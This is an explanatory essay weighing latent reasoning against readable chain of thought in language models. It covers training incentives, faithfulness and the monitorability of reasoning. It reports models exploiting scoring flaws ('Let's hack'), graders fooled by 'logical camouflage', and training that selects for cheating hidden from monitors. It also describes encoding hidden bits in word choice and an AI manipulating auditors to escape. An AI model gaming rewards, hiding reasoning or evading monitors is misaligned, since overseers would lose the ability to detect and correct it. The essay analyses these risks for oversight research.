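# Is avoiding fabricated explanations the main reason to prefer latent reasoning over readable reasoning in AI?

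## Visible reasoning, latent reasoning and the claim in question

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Many current models write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. This text is called the chain of thought (CoT), visible reasoning or the trace. In latent reasoning, a model instead carries its intermediate steps in vectors, which are long lists of numbers that go back into the network without becoming words. These vectors are informally called "neuralese" when no person can read them.

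One argument for latent reasoning is that it avoids explanations that don't reflect the computation behind them. According to this argument, if people or automated graders reward a model's written reasoning for looking good, the model learns to write good-looking reasoning, whether or not that reasoning produced the answer. A model that reasons in vectors produces no reasoning text for them to grade. Whether the argument holds depends on how the two kinds of reasoning work and what training actually rewards.

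### How writing lets a model compute for longer

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word from the model's fixed vocabulary. To produce the next token, the model first turns each token so far into a vector, called an embedding. The vectors then go through a stack of layers, which mix information between positions and transform the result. One trip through the stack is called a forward pass, and it ends with a vector at the last position *t*, the hidden state *h_t*. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, write the final step as softmax(*Wh_t*). The model multiplies the hidden state by a matrix *W* to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. The model then draws one token from those probabilities, adds it to the text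 and repeats the procedure.

A model has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many dependent steps it can compute in one pass. Each layer can do many calculations in parallel, but it cannot use a result that only a later layer will compute. Suppose a problem requires two hundred small calculations, each needing the result of the one before, and the network has sixty layers. A single pass will probably not finish the problem, although some chains have shortcuts and one layer may manage more than one step. If the model writes down an intermediate result, that token enters at the bottom layer on the next pass and the calculation continues from there.

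In a transformer, the design behind nearly all frontier models, information can get from late layers back to early ones only through the chain of thought (CoT). For this reason, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe the CoT as working memory in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) traces step-by-step reasoning to 2022, when people found that asking a model to think step by step gave better answers to simple logic and math problems. Starting with OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers trained models to do this unprompted.

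In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) of Google DeepMind measure this limit as the longest chain of dependent operations between one human-readable point and the next. An operation takes at most two numbers, so adding up *n* numbers counts as about log₂ *n* steps (pairs first, then pairs of pairs). For Google's Gemma 3 family, they calculated upper bounds by hand of 4,490 steps for the 1-billion-parameter model, the smallest they examined, and 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter model. A longer CoT increases the total step-by-step computation but barely changes these figures, because every written token counts as readable and restarts the count.

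Much depends on whether the tokens are readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that no precise definition of interpretability can settle this. They argue that models first learn by imitating human writing and so tend to use words as people do. Training on hard problems separately rewards text that helps solve them, and they acknowledge that much more of this training could weaken their argument. Korbak and colleagues similarly caution that although hard tasks force some information into the CoT, nothing forces that information to be understandable or to include everything that matters.

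### Feeding back a vector instead of a word

Drawing a token discards most of what the hidden state contained. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, call this apparently wasteful. In their own model the hidden state is a list of 5,280 numbers, while a choice among the 65,536 tokens of its vocabulary conveys at most 16 bits. Latent reasoning leaves out the draw. With *e*(*x*) for the embedding of token *x*, the difference fits on one line:

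$$\text{visible: next input} = e(x_{t+1}),\;\; x_{t+1} \sim \mathrm{softmax}(W h_t) \qquad\qquad \text{latent: next input} = h_t$$

Coconut (short for "chain of continuous thought"), which Hao and colleagues at Meta published in December 2024, is the simplest version of latent reasoning. A marker after the question switches the model into latent mode. For a set number of steps, the model uses each hidden state, which the researchers call a continuous thought, as its next input. A second marker switches the model back to words for the answer.

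An ordinary model has never received its own hidden states as input, so it needs training to use them. The Meta researchers start with a model that writes out its solutions and remove the written steps in stages. At stage *k*, continuous thoughts replace the first *k* written steps, and the model is trained only to predict the remaining text. This objective rewards a continuous thought only for helping to predict that text, so the thought need not mean the same as the step it replaced. Backpropagation (the standard procedure for working out how each weight contributed to an error) cannot run through a randomly sampled word, but it can run from the answer back through every continuous thought because none of them is sampled.

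*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) drops the stages. During training, one network does two runs on each problem. In the "teacher" run it works through a written solution, and in the "student" run it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. The training compares the internal activations of the two runs at the colon in "The answer is:" and penalizes the difference at every layer. By that point the activations should hold whatever the written steps contributed, so matching them trains the student run to reach the same state without writing the steps. The researchers leave the last written step out of the teacher's text because the teacher run could otherwise copy the result from it, and its activations would then hold little reasoning worth matching. CODI also passes each thought through a small extra network before feeding it back.

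Coconut and CODI both start from written reasoning, as *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) explains in its side-by-side account. Written reasoning therefore shaped their vectors, even though the vectors never appear as text. The published tests of both methods mostly use very small models, such as GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama.

Recurrent depth puts the extra computation somewhere else, inside the production of a single token. The model of Geiping and colleagues has three parts. A prelude *P* turns the text **x** into vectors **e**. A core block *R* runs *r* times over, each time taking in **e** and its own previous output, starting from random noise **s**₀. A coda *C* turns the last state into probabilities **p** for the next token:

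$$\mathbf{e} = P(\mathbf{x}), \qquad \mathbf{s}_i = R(\mathbf{e}, \mathbf{s}_{i-1}) \;\text{ for } i = 1,\dots,r, \qquad \mathbf{p} = C(\mathbf{s}_r)$$

The model has only eight distinct layers: two in the prelude, four in the core and two in the coda. Running the core 32 times gives an effective depth of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers. The researchers varied the number of loops at random during training and used standard text, so the model needs no worked solutions to imitate. It still outputs words after the loops, and a model like this can also write a chain of thought.

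Some designs fall between fully readable and fully hidden reasoning. *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026) describes a hybrid that draws a token as usual but merges its embedding with the previous hidden state before feeding it back. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) compare designs by how much serial computation they can do without producing anything readable. For Coconut, this is the depth of one pass times the number of latent steps. A hundred such steps through a network as deep as the smallest of those Gemma models would involve roughly 449,000 dependent operations with no readable point between them. For a looped model, it is the depth of the loop times the number of loops, which may be no more than usual (60 layers run twice in place of 120 layers) or far more. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may use loops of this kind, according to press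 reports, though the company's chief scientist has put its depth within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

### Legible and faithful are different properties

A trace is legible if a person can read and understand it. It is faithful if it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, an early study from the AI company Anthropic, tested the second property by tampering with the trace, for instance by inserting mistakes, and watching how the model's predictions changed. If they stay the same whatever the text contains, the text was probably not doing the work. The two properties can occur in any combination:

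- Legible and faithful: a model writes "Let's hack" and then exploits a flaw in the way its task is scored. Korbak and colleagues cite cases like this. The faithfulness is an inference from what the model does next, though a fairly safe one.
- Legible and unfaithful: a model gets the question "Is X bigger than Y?" and, separately, "Is Y bigger than X?". It answers yes both times, with a coherent argument for each. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found models that sometimes do this. Something other than the stated comparison seems to settle the answer.
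- Illegible and faithful: a trace wanders between English and Chinese, as those of DeepSeek's experimental model R1-Zero tended to. Someone who knows only one of the languages cannot follow it, even if the answer depends on every step.
- Illegible and unfaithful: a model prints a row of dots, then the right answer. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers at New York University got "meaningless filler tokens" to work in place of a readable CoT. The extra passes may help the model, but the dots give a reader no account of what it computed.

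A fabricated rationale is a plausible explanation that does not reflect how the model reached the answer. The term does not imply an intent to deceive. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) makes the same distinction by requiring that a trace be both interpretable to people and true to the model's underlying reasoning.

The CoT also differs from the final explanation, which is the account a model gives the user after it finishes reasoning. A fluent explanation does not show that the CoT was legible. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* found that QwQ and DeepSeek's R1 and R1-Zero often mixed nonsensical phrases and random words into their CoTs, then gave coherent final responses.

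Overseers care about a third property, monitorability, which is how well they can tell what a model is doing from what they can observe. It doesn't require full faithfulness, since a trace that omits half the computation may still reveal a plan to cheat. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores two parts of it separately, legibility and coverage. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) distinguishes three ways to fail: the trace may lack the relevant information, it may contain the information in a form nobody can follow, or it may state the information clearly and the monitor may still get it wrong. A fabricated rationale can cause the first failure while making it appear that monitoring has succeeded.

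### What training rewards

The simplest way to shape a model's reasoning is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect examples of good text and adjust the model to make that text more probable. If the examples include worked reasoning, the model learns the style of the reasoning as well as the answers. DeepSeek used such examples when it turned R1-Zero into the released model R1, partly to stop the model from mixing languages.

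In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, and training makes the higher-scoring attempts more likely. An outcome reward depends only on the final result, for example whether a program passes its tests or a proof checker accepts a proof. It still affects the reasoning trace, because training reinforces whatever text preceded a success. A trace reward depends on the content or appearance of the trace itself. Developers might reward shorter reasoning, valid steps or a particular style, or penalize offensive content. Process supervision, which shapes the reasoning as well as the result, is one form of trace reward.

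Many tasks have no exact check. The forum post *neuralese is actually probably good for alignment* gives the example of inventing a joke. For such tasks, developers usually have people grade a sample of outputs, then train a second network, the reward model, to predict those grades and score the far larger number of outputs generated in training. The model being trained can find outputs that the reward model scores higher than people would. If the reward model is given only the final answer, these scoring errors lead to bad answers. If it is also given the CoT, the model can use its reasoning to obtain a high score it doesn't deserve.

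Even a grader that never sees the CoT may affect it. Korbak and colleagues point out that the same weights commonly produce both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to score well with a reward model can also change the reasoning, an effect called spillover. They also mention a less direct route, in which people who see the CoT while rating answers may let it sway the ratings that a reward model then learns from.

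### The claim in four parts

The published work closest to the claim is *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, a position paper from Arizona State University by Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025). They argue that human-sounding traces give users false confidence in wrong answers. They also see the demand for readable text as a burden on the model, and suggest that without it a model could use "any vector from the embedding space" for its intermediate steps. But they say that developers typically apply no direct pressure to the trace, and they suspect that it sounds human because models imitate human text. Their case for vectors therefore does not depend on graders having rewarded a style of reasoning.

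Two posts on the forum LessWrong come closer to addressing the incentive to fabricate explanations. *latent reasoning models might be a good thing* argues partly that pressure on the output should spill over less into latent thoughts, because they look so unlike output text. Its author thinks the post's main point is about 80% likely to be false. *neuralese is actually probably good for alignment* proposes training a latent reasoner on examples of good answers, with backpropagation through the whole chain of vectors, so that many tasks would involve no reward model that could be fooled. This argument covers anything that gullible graders might encourage, and fabricated explanations are only one example.

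For the avoidance of fabricated explanations to be the main reason to prefer latent reasoning, four things have to be true, and each is open to test:

1. Training rewards reasoning that looks good. The reward may be direct, through a trace reward, or it may arrive by spillover. A model trained purely on outcomes, with no grader of style anywhere, would offer little support here.
2. This reward produces fabricated rationales. It need not: a reward for reasoning that looks valid could also yield reasoning that is valid, and Korbak and colleagues think it plausible that some process supervision would improve models. Fabrication can also have other causes, imitation among them.
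3. Latent reasoning escapes the pressure. A vector that feeds the next step is part of the computation and offers no account of it, so there is no rationale in it to fabricate. But the model may still owe the user a final explanation in words, and a reward on those words can change the weights that produce the vectors.
4. The benefit outranks the other reasons for latent reasoning, such as fewer tokens, more information carried from step to step and the chance to keep several options open at once. Someone could accept everything about graders and fabrication and still want latent reasoning mainly because it is faster.

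Whether the benefit outweighs the loss is a separate question. Latent reasoning removes text that an overseer could have read, including the parts that were true. Even if fabricated rationales were common and latent reasoning eliminated them, the trade might still be a bad one if overseers could catch some misbehavior only by reading the imperfect text.

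## How training can reward a good-looking explanation

Suppose a developer wants a model to get answers right and also wants its CoT to look good. For a question *x*, the model writes a trace *c* and then an answer *a*. A checker gives the answer a reward *R*(*a*), here 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. A grader gives the trace a score *S*(*c*) between 0 and 1 for how good it looks, and a weight λ sets how much that score counts. Training adjusts the model's weights θ to increase the average total:

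$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{\,c\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x),\;a\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,c)}\big[\,R(a)+\lambda S(c)\,\big]$$

Here π_θ stands for the probabilities the model assigns to text, and 𝔼 for the average over many attempts.

Neither the checker nor the grader comes with a formula that a computer could differentiate. The lecture notes for Stanford CS229, a machine learning course, derive the usual way around this, the policy gradient. It differentiates the probability of each attempt and multiplies the result by the reward the attempt earned, so high-scoring attempts become more likely. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Verifiable Rewards*, split this update into one term for the trace and one for the answer. For the objective above, the split gives:

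$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\big[(p(c)+\lambda S(c)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[(R(a)-b')\,\nabla\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x,c)\big]$$

Here *p*(*c*) is the chance that the model answers correctly after writing trace *c*. The baselines *b* and *b′* are typical scores for the same question, so only better-than-usual attempts gain probability. *S*(*c*) drops out of the second term because the trace is written before the answer, so a different answer cannot change how the trace looks.

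With λ = 0, the trace term depends only on *p*(*c*) − *b*. Training makes a trace more likely if the model answers correctly after it more often than usual, regardless of how the trace looks. Korbak and colleagues compare such a trace to the network's activations, which training shapes only through their contribution to the final answer. Latent vectors are shaped the same way. So a developer can keep the text and remove the direct reward for looks by not grading the trace.

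Training without a grader is harder when no program can check the answer, as with a long written proof. For such cases, Tang and colleagues propose JEPO, which scores a reasoning trace by how probable it makes a reference answer. JEPO matched ordinary reinforcement learning on checkable math problems. On proofs, models trained with it predicted the reference text better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning. The method still needs reference proofs, which someone has usually polished.

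### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A model can write in two styles. An honest, messy trace records its real false starts, leads to the right answer 80% of the time and gets a look score of 0.3. A polished, fabricated trace presents a clean derivation that the model did not use. It leads to the right answer 78% of the time and gets a look score of 0.9. The average totals are 0.80 + 0.3λ and 0.78 + 0.9λ, so fabrication wins once

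$$\lambda>\frac{0.80-0.78}{0.9-0.3}=\frac{0.02}{0.6}\approx 0.033$$

| Weight on looks (λ) | Honest, messy | Polished, fabricated |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.780 |
| 0.02 | 0.806 | 0.798 |
| 0.033 | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| 0.1 | 0.830 | 0.870 |

The threshold is low because the difference in how good the two styles look is thirty times the difference in their accuracy. If the fabricated style got only 20% of answers right, λ would have to exceed 1 before training favored it. This suggests that the pressure to fabricate is stronger on problems the model could answer without its trace than on problems it can solve only by using it.

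Crossing the threshold doesn't necessarily make every trace fabricated. Developers often add a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model, and Tang and colleagues include one in their general objective. If only the mix of styles can change, the best ratio of fabricated to honest traces is the starting ratio times exp(Δ/β), where Δ is the difference in average totals between the two styles. At λ = 0.1, Δ is 0.04. A model that starts with 10% fabricated traces would then end up with about 20% if β = 0.05, and about 86% if β = 0.01.

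The example also leaves out a third style, a trace that is both honest and polished. With 80% accuracy and a look score of 0.9, it would beat both others at any positive λ. Rewarding how a trace looks therefore produces fabrication only if the model rarely finds this style, or if an honest account of what it did could never look good. The second condition seems plausible for a model that guessed because the problem resembled others it had seen. Its honest account would be "this looks like problems where the answer was 12", and editing can't turn that into a derivation.

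### Where the pressure goes when nobody grades the trace

If the trace stays visible and nobody grades it, λ is 0 and the honest style scores only 0.02 higher. If both styles led to the right answer 80% of the time, they would earn the same reward, and training would favor neither. Removing the grader therefore removes the incentive to fabricate but doesn't create an incentive to be honest.

λ can be above 0 even when developers intend it to be 0. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* (2026) recounts that graders accidentally had access to the CoT in some training of recent OpenAI models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026) describes an error at Anthropic that exposed about 8% of CoTs to the reward function. In the invented example, 8% exposure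 would make training favor the good-looking explanation only if the weight on looks were above about 0.42 in the exposed attempts (0.033 divided by 0.08).

Now suppose the reasoning is latent, but the model writes a final explanation *e* after the answer and a grader scores it with weight μ. The objective becomes 𝔼[*R*(*a*) + μ*S*(*e*)]. The explanation can't affect the answer it follows, so suppose accuracy is 80% either way. The average reward is then 0.80 + 0.3μ for a candid explanation and 0.80 + 0.9μ for a polished fabrication, so training favors fabrication whenever μ is above zero. The incentive to look good now applies to the explanation instead of the trace, and fabrication no longer reduces accuracy by 0.02.

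If training grades a model's explanation but not its visible trace, it puts the same pressure on the explanation. But a reader can then compare the explanation with the trace.

Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, analyzes a setup much like the latent case. An AI thinks in private, possibly for hours, and then prints a proposed step. People audit a small share of the printouts before anyone acts on them, and their judgments train the AI. Byrnes expects the explanations to become more elaborate and then subtly manipulative, with outright disinformation where the auditors can't check. He still considers this much less bad than an AI manipulating its auditors into helping it escape.

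The latent vectors don't escape the grader's influence either. The probability of the explanation depends on the vectors **z** that came before it, and **z** depends on the weights. Backpropagation can therefore run from the explanation's score into the vectors:

$$\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(e\mid x,\mathbf z,a)\;\text{ includes }\;\frac{\partial \log \pi_\theta(e\mid x,\mathbf z,a)}{\partial \mathbf z}\cdot\frac{\partial \mathbf z}{\partial\theta}$$

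In this way, training could shape the vectors to prepare a persuasive explanation. It could also do this to a written trace, since it would reinforce any trace that preceded a high-scoring explanation. But if a written trace contained "make this sound rigorous", people could read it.

### Why honest and fabricated reasoning can score the same

A grader sees a model's text but not the computation behind it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from Fudan University (Wang, Tian et al., 2026), makes this central to its account of fabrication. Developers want many things from a model, including truthfulness and safety, but a reward compresses them all into one number, so very different behaviors can get the same score. A flawed grader might score a valid proof and a completely made-up argument equally. The survey calls such a set of behaviors an equivalence class and argues that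 training moves the model toward whichever member is easier or more reliable to produce. If the grader rewards answers that look logical, a confident fake explanation also scores higher than an admission of uncertainty.

The objective discourages admitting uncertainty because "I'm not sure" has a lower *S*. Favoring the trace that is easier to produce requires a further assumption, because when two traces earn exactly the same reward, the expected gradient favors neither. A penalty on length could break the tie, or the model might find the shortcut earlier in training.

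Wang and colleagues extend the argument to rewards based only on the final answer, which they think encourage models to guess and fabricate the reasoning. With λ = 0, this works only if guessing is as accurate as deriving the answer, which can happen when, for instance, the prompt contains a hint that gives the answer away. A model that copies the hint then gets full reward whether or not its trace mentions doing so. Outcome rewards therefore don't penalize this kind of fabrication, which is a weaker effect than rewarding it.

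### Spillover from the final explanation

The policy gradient also gives a rough size for spillover into a trace that nobody scores. Suppose an explanation scores above its baseline by an amount *A*, and training takes a step of size η to make it more likely. To a first approximation, the log-probability of a trace *c* then changes by

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x)\;\approx\;\eta A\;\nabla\log\pi_\theta(c\mid x)\cdot\nabla\log\pi_\theta(e\mid x,c,a)$$

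The product on the right measures how much the same changes to the weights would make both texts more likely. If the model learns to write "it clearly follows that" in its explanations, the phrase probably becomes more likely in its traces too. If the two kinds of text depend on unrelated weights, the product is near zero and there is little spillover. Korbak and colleagues describe spillover as a possibility but do not measure it.

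The formula gives some support to the LessWrong argument that this pressure should affect latent thoughts less because they look unlike explanations. But the product depends on shared weights, and latent thoughts and explanations can share many weights despite looking different. The explanation's score also has the direct path to latent vectors described above, which sampled words block.

Older models reasoned in writing only when someone asked them to, and the written steps were part of their output, so training on the output shaped those steps directly. Korbak and colleagues note that the steps faced the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other output.

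They also describe a slower route, over several rounds of training. Suppose developers read the traces to find cheating, fix each loophole they discover and train again. They will tend to remove the cheating that is explicit in the traces and miss the rest, so repeated rounds select for concealment even though no single round rewards it.

### Learning from polished examples

A model can also learn to write polished rationales by imitation, with no reward for looks anywhere. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, point out that textbooks contain advanced proofs but not the thinking that led to them. For simple algebra, the written steps are more or less how a person finds the answer. For hard problems, they picture the process as

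$$q\to z_1\to\dots\to z_K\to(s_1,\dots,s_n,a)$$

where *q* is the question, the *z*'s are thoughts that nobody wrote down, and the *s*'s are the steps of the published solution.

Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, in which a line rotates around one point of a set until it hits another, which becomes the new pivot. The solution takes a few sentences, but only a handful of the more than 600 contestants found it. Most tried standard tools that didn't work, while those who succeeded experimented with the geometry first. The written solution starts by choosing a line that divides the points into roughly equal groups, and readers will struggle to see why until they know the rest. A model that imitates such solutions learns to start with steps that the text gives no reason for.

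Developers also produce good-looking explanations when they generate reasoning from answers they already have. *STaR* (2022), an early method for training a model on its own reasoning, showed the model the correct answer to each problem it had got wrong, asked for a rationale and trained the model on the results. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) did something similar for one of its comparisons. It gave a teacher model both question and answer and asked for the reasoning steps, which had to begin with "Okay, ". This produced usable traces for 2,408 of 2,674 examples. *Beyond the Answer* (2026) has a teacher rewrite a student model's faulty reasoning so that it arrives at a supplied answer. The teacher is instructed not to invent facts to justify the answer or mention that it was supplied.

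*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) tested how much a teacher relies on the answer it sees by swapping in wrong answers. The teacher followed the planted answer 59.1% of the time, about 46 percentage points above the chance baseline. In one case it wrote "option A is correct because" and went on to rule out C, the right answer. The gap is large, though the test was small, with about 40 questions in each of two subjects.

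Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, measure the dependence in three ways. One is the overlap in wording between trace and answer. Another is how much easier the trace makes it to predict the answer. The third, trajectory anchoring, compares the model's uncertainty *H* about each of the trace's *T* tokens with and without the answer in view:

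$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{traj}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big[H(c_t\mid q,c_{<t})-H(c_t\mid q,a,c_{<t})\Big]$$

High trajectory anchoring means that knowing the answer guided the writing throughout. When the researchers told the model not to reveal the answer until the end, the overlap in wording fell but trajectory anchoring rose, so the trace looked more like independent reasoning even though the answer guided it more. Their explanation is that a model has to keep track of an answer to avoid mentioning it.

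They argue that such traces teach student models a linear, confident style without exploration, which fails on unfamiliar problems. To fix this, they have the model outline the kinds of step it will take, such as planning, inference or backtracking, and then write the trace from the outline. This reduced all three measures, and one version improved benchmark results by up to 10 points compared with telling the model to hide the answer. Fabrication of this kind therefore lowers accuracy, so developers have a reason to fix it apart from oversight.

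Latent reasoning does not obviously remove the source of the problem, since Coconut and CODI also learn from written solutions, which may omit some of the reasoning behind them.

### Text that training no longer needs

A reasoning trace can stop affecting the answer even if training never rewarded how the trace looks. In another invented example, a model decides warranty claims. Early in training it is right 60% of the time, or 90% if it first writes down the purchase date. Writing the note raises the average reward by 0.30, so training makes it common. Later the network learns to use the date straight from the claim form and is right 90% of the time with or without the note. Writing the note then has no advantage, so the expected gradient is zero and training doesn't remove the habit. The model continues to write "bought in March, so still under warranty", but deleting that sentence would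 no longer change the decision.

Such leftovers are informally called vestigial reasoning, after organs that have lost their function. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes faithful reasoning as a process in which the prompt influences the answer through the CoT. Here the prompt has come to influence the answer directly instead, though the text still looks plausible and agrees with the answer.

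Training can also reinforce useless text by chance. Simple versions of reinforcement learning give every token in a successful attempt the same credit, so a phrase that happened to appear in several successful attempts becomes more likely even if it contributed nothing. These accidents would cancel out over infinitely many attempts, but real training stops long before then.

On this account, the warranty note is a fabricated rationale even if the model is not deceitful and no grader scores its style. If leftovers like this are common, setting λ to 0 will not make traces faithful, and the leftovers would be poor evidence that graders cause fabrication. Consistent with this account, *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam et al., 2026) found that reinforcement learning made solutions more accurate without making the traces more valid.

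Text that looks useless may still help a model reason. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains of Thought*, a commenter describes mentally chanting "math math math" to get into the right frame of mind and suggests that odd tokens might do the same for a model. A length penalty would probably remove much of the text that doesn't help. But that penalty is itself a trace reward, with *S*(*c*) equal to minus the length, and Korbak and colleagues warn that it might make a model skip important reasoning steps.

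### Whether to reward the steps themselves

In 2023, before the current generation of reasoning models, OpenAI expected that rewarding a model's reasoning would make that reasoning more trustworthy. Its *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* compared a reward model trained on feedback about each step with one trained only on final results. The researchers generated many solutions to each problem in MATH, a standard set of competition problems, and selected the one each reward model rated highest. The step-based model selected correct solutions more often, and its lead grew with the number of candidates. OpenAI called this a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better. It argued that rewarding steps people approve of makes interpretable reasoning more likely, while rewarding results alone might reward a bad process.

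This is a reasonable argument for mathematics, where valid steps tend to lead to right answers and a competent grader can tell whether a step is valid, so *S* and *R* mostly favor the same traces. But the experiment tested how well reward models choose among finished solutions, not whether the written steps matched the computation that produced them. A model could write valid steps for an answer it had reached some other way. OpenAI also said it was unknown how far the results would extend beyond math.

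Step-by-step graders have since shown weaknesses too. Wang and colleagues cite work in which these graders scored longer steps higher even when the logic was the same. They also describe "logical camouflage", where a model learns to write steps that the reward model scores as sound but that have no functional connection to the final answer.

Byrnes at first found the label misleading, because each printed step may look like part of a process but is also the outcome of earlier hidden thinking. In an ordinary chain of thought, the hidden part between two tokens is a single forward pass. In a latent reasoner that prints an occasional summary, it could be nearly all of the thinking. Byrnes came to accept that the audited version solves a narrower problem. It never rewards an AI for the effects of its actions in the world, so it doesn't reinforce small grabs for power that happen to succeed. More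 seriously, Byrnes suspects that an AI trained this way might be unable to do anything significant. Byrnes has in mind agents that learn somewhat as brains do, and cautions that the argument might not apply to language models.

Readable text can also carry information in patterns that people can't decode. A model might write "so" or "therefore" depending on some intermediate result, then use that word choice later in its reasoning. Forty such choices would hold forty bits, and every sentence would still read normally. Outcome rewards encourage any pattern that helps, whether or not people can decode it, and a readability grader won't penalize patterns it doesn't detect. A developer could instead reward reasoning that stays useful after a second model paraphrases it. Paraphrasing would disrupt a code that depends on wording, provided that the second model varies the text widely enough and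 the text can't influence how it paraphrases.

A trace reward can score faithfulness instead of appearance. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) suggests using tests of faithfulness as training objectives. One such test changes a factor in the question that the trace described as decisive, then checks whether the answer changes as the trace implies. If *S* measured this in the worked example, the honest trace might score 0.9 and the fabricated one 0.3, and a higher λ would then increase the honest trace's lead. How well this works would depend heavily on how many questions the test covers, because a model could learn to be consistent on the kinds of change it meets in training and still fabricate elsewhere.

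## The arguments for latent reasoning, and how fabrication ranks among them

Most researchers who build latent reasoning systems do so to help models reason in fewer steps, pass more information from one step to the next, or consider several possibilities at once, rather than to stop them from making up explanations. When their papers mention that written reasoning can be unfaithful, they usually do so after giving these other reasons.

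### Fewer steps

Latent reasoning is faster than written reasoning mainly because it takes fewer steps. Each latent step takes almost as much computation as a written one, since the model still does a forward pass and skips only the conversion into a word and back. Shen and colleagues had CODI solve grade-school math problems with six continuous thoughts and two marker tokens. It ran about 2.7 times as fast as a model that wrote bare equations and about 5.9 times as fast as one that wrote full sentences.

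Shorter text could achieve part of this. The equations were 3.1 times as long as CODI's reasoning and the sentences 7.8 times as long, so switching from sentences to equations shortens the reasoning by a factor of about 2.5. People can read equations, and in these tests the models that wrote them were more accurate than those that wrote sentences.

Latent reasoning also makes training slower. When an ordinary model learns from a known text, it can predict every word in parallel, because it already has the words that come before each one. Latent thoughts have to be computed in sequence, because each depends on the one before. Hao and colleagues need *n* + 1 sequential forward passes to train on *n* thoughts. *AI 2027*, a scenario of future AI development from April 2025, guesses that leading companies had not adopted latent reasoning because the performance gain was small compared with the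 slowdown. The slowdown matters less in reinforcement learning, where a model has to produce its attempts one step at a time anyway. *13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs*, a list from the research group Aether, suggests that latent reasoning could become more attractive as companies use more of their computing power for reinforcement learning.

Looped models save memory rather than steps. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a family of them, called Ouro, in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models*. The versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters matched standard models with 4 and 8 billion on most benchmarks. But Ouro runs its layers up to four times per token, so it may not save any computation. Geiping and colleagues also say their looped model needs less memory than a model that writes long chains of thought.

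### How much a vector can carry

Another common argument concerns how much information a model can pass from the end of one forward pass to the start of the next. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 17 bits. A hidden vector of 2,560 numbers, each stored in 16 bits, takes up far more:

$$\log_2 100{,}000\approx 16.6\ \text{bits}\qquad\qquad 2{,}560\times 16=40{,}960\ \text{bits}$$

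A model's hidden state can hold about 2,500 times as much information as a single text token. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) bases its case for latent reasoning on a comparison like this, and *AI 2027* puts the potential gain at over 1,000 times.

A vector's storage size is only an upper bound on the information a network can use, because the network responds in the same way to many vectors that differ only slightly. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much a model can read from one vector. They froze a language model and adjusted a single input vector until the model could reproduce a given text from it. In Llama-3.2-1B, the adjusted vectors supplied about 2,120 bits each, or 6.5% of the 32,768 bits that a vector takes up. A latent reasoning model may fit less usable information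 into each vector, because it has to compute the vector in one pass, while the researchers ran a separate search for each one.

The 17 bits for a token are an upper bound too, since they assume that every token is equally likely. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced up to 512 tokens of a book from one vector, or around 4 bits per token. By these measurements, one vector can carry up to 130 tokens at 17 bits each, or about 500 tokens of ordinary prose. Both figures are well below 2,500, but a vector can still carry far more than a single token.

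As *AI 2027* explains, attention already lets an ordinary model use the vectors it computed for earlier tokens, so the limit applies only to results from late layers. Existing latent methods also seem to use little of the available capacity. For example, CODI's six latent thoughts replace roughly 25 tokens of equations, or about four tokens per thought.

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* also replies that choosing a token may discard mostly information the model doesn't need, and spare the early layers from handling it. Discrete tokens may also make errors easier to correct. *What is neuralese?*, a critical post from September 2026, called the benefits of neuralese theoretical and said nobody had really demonstrated them.

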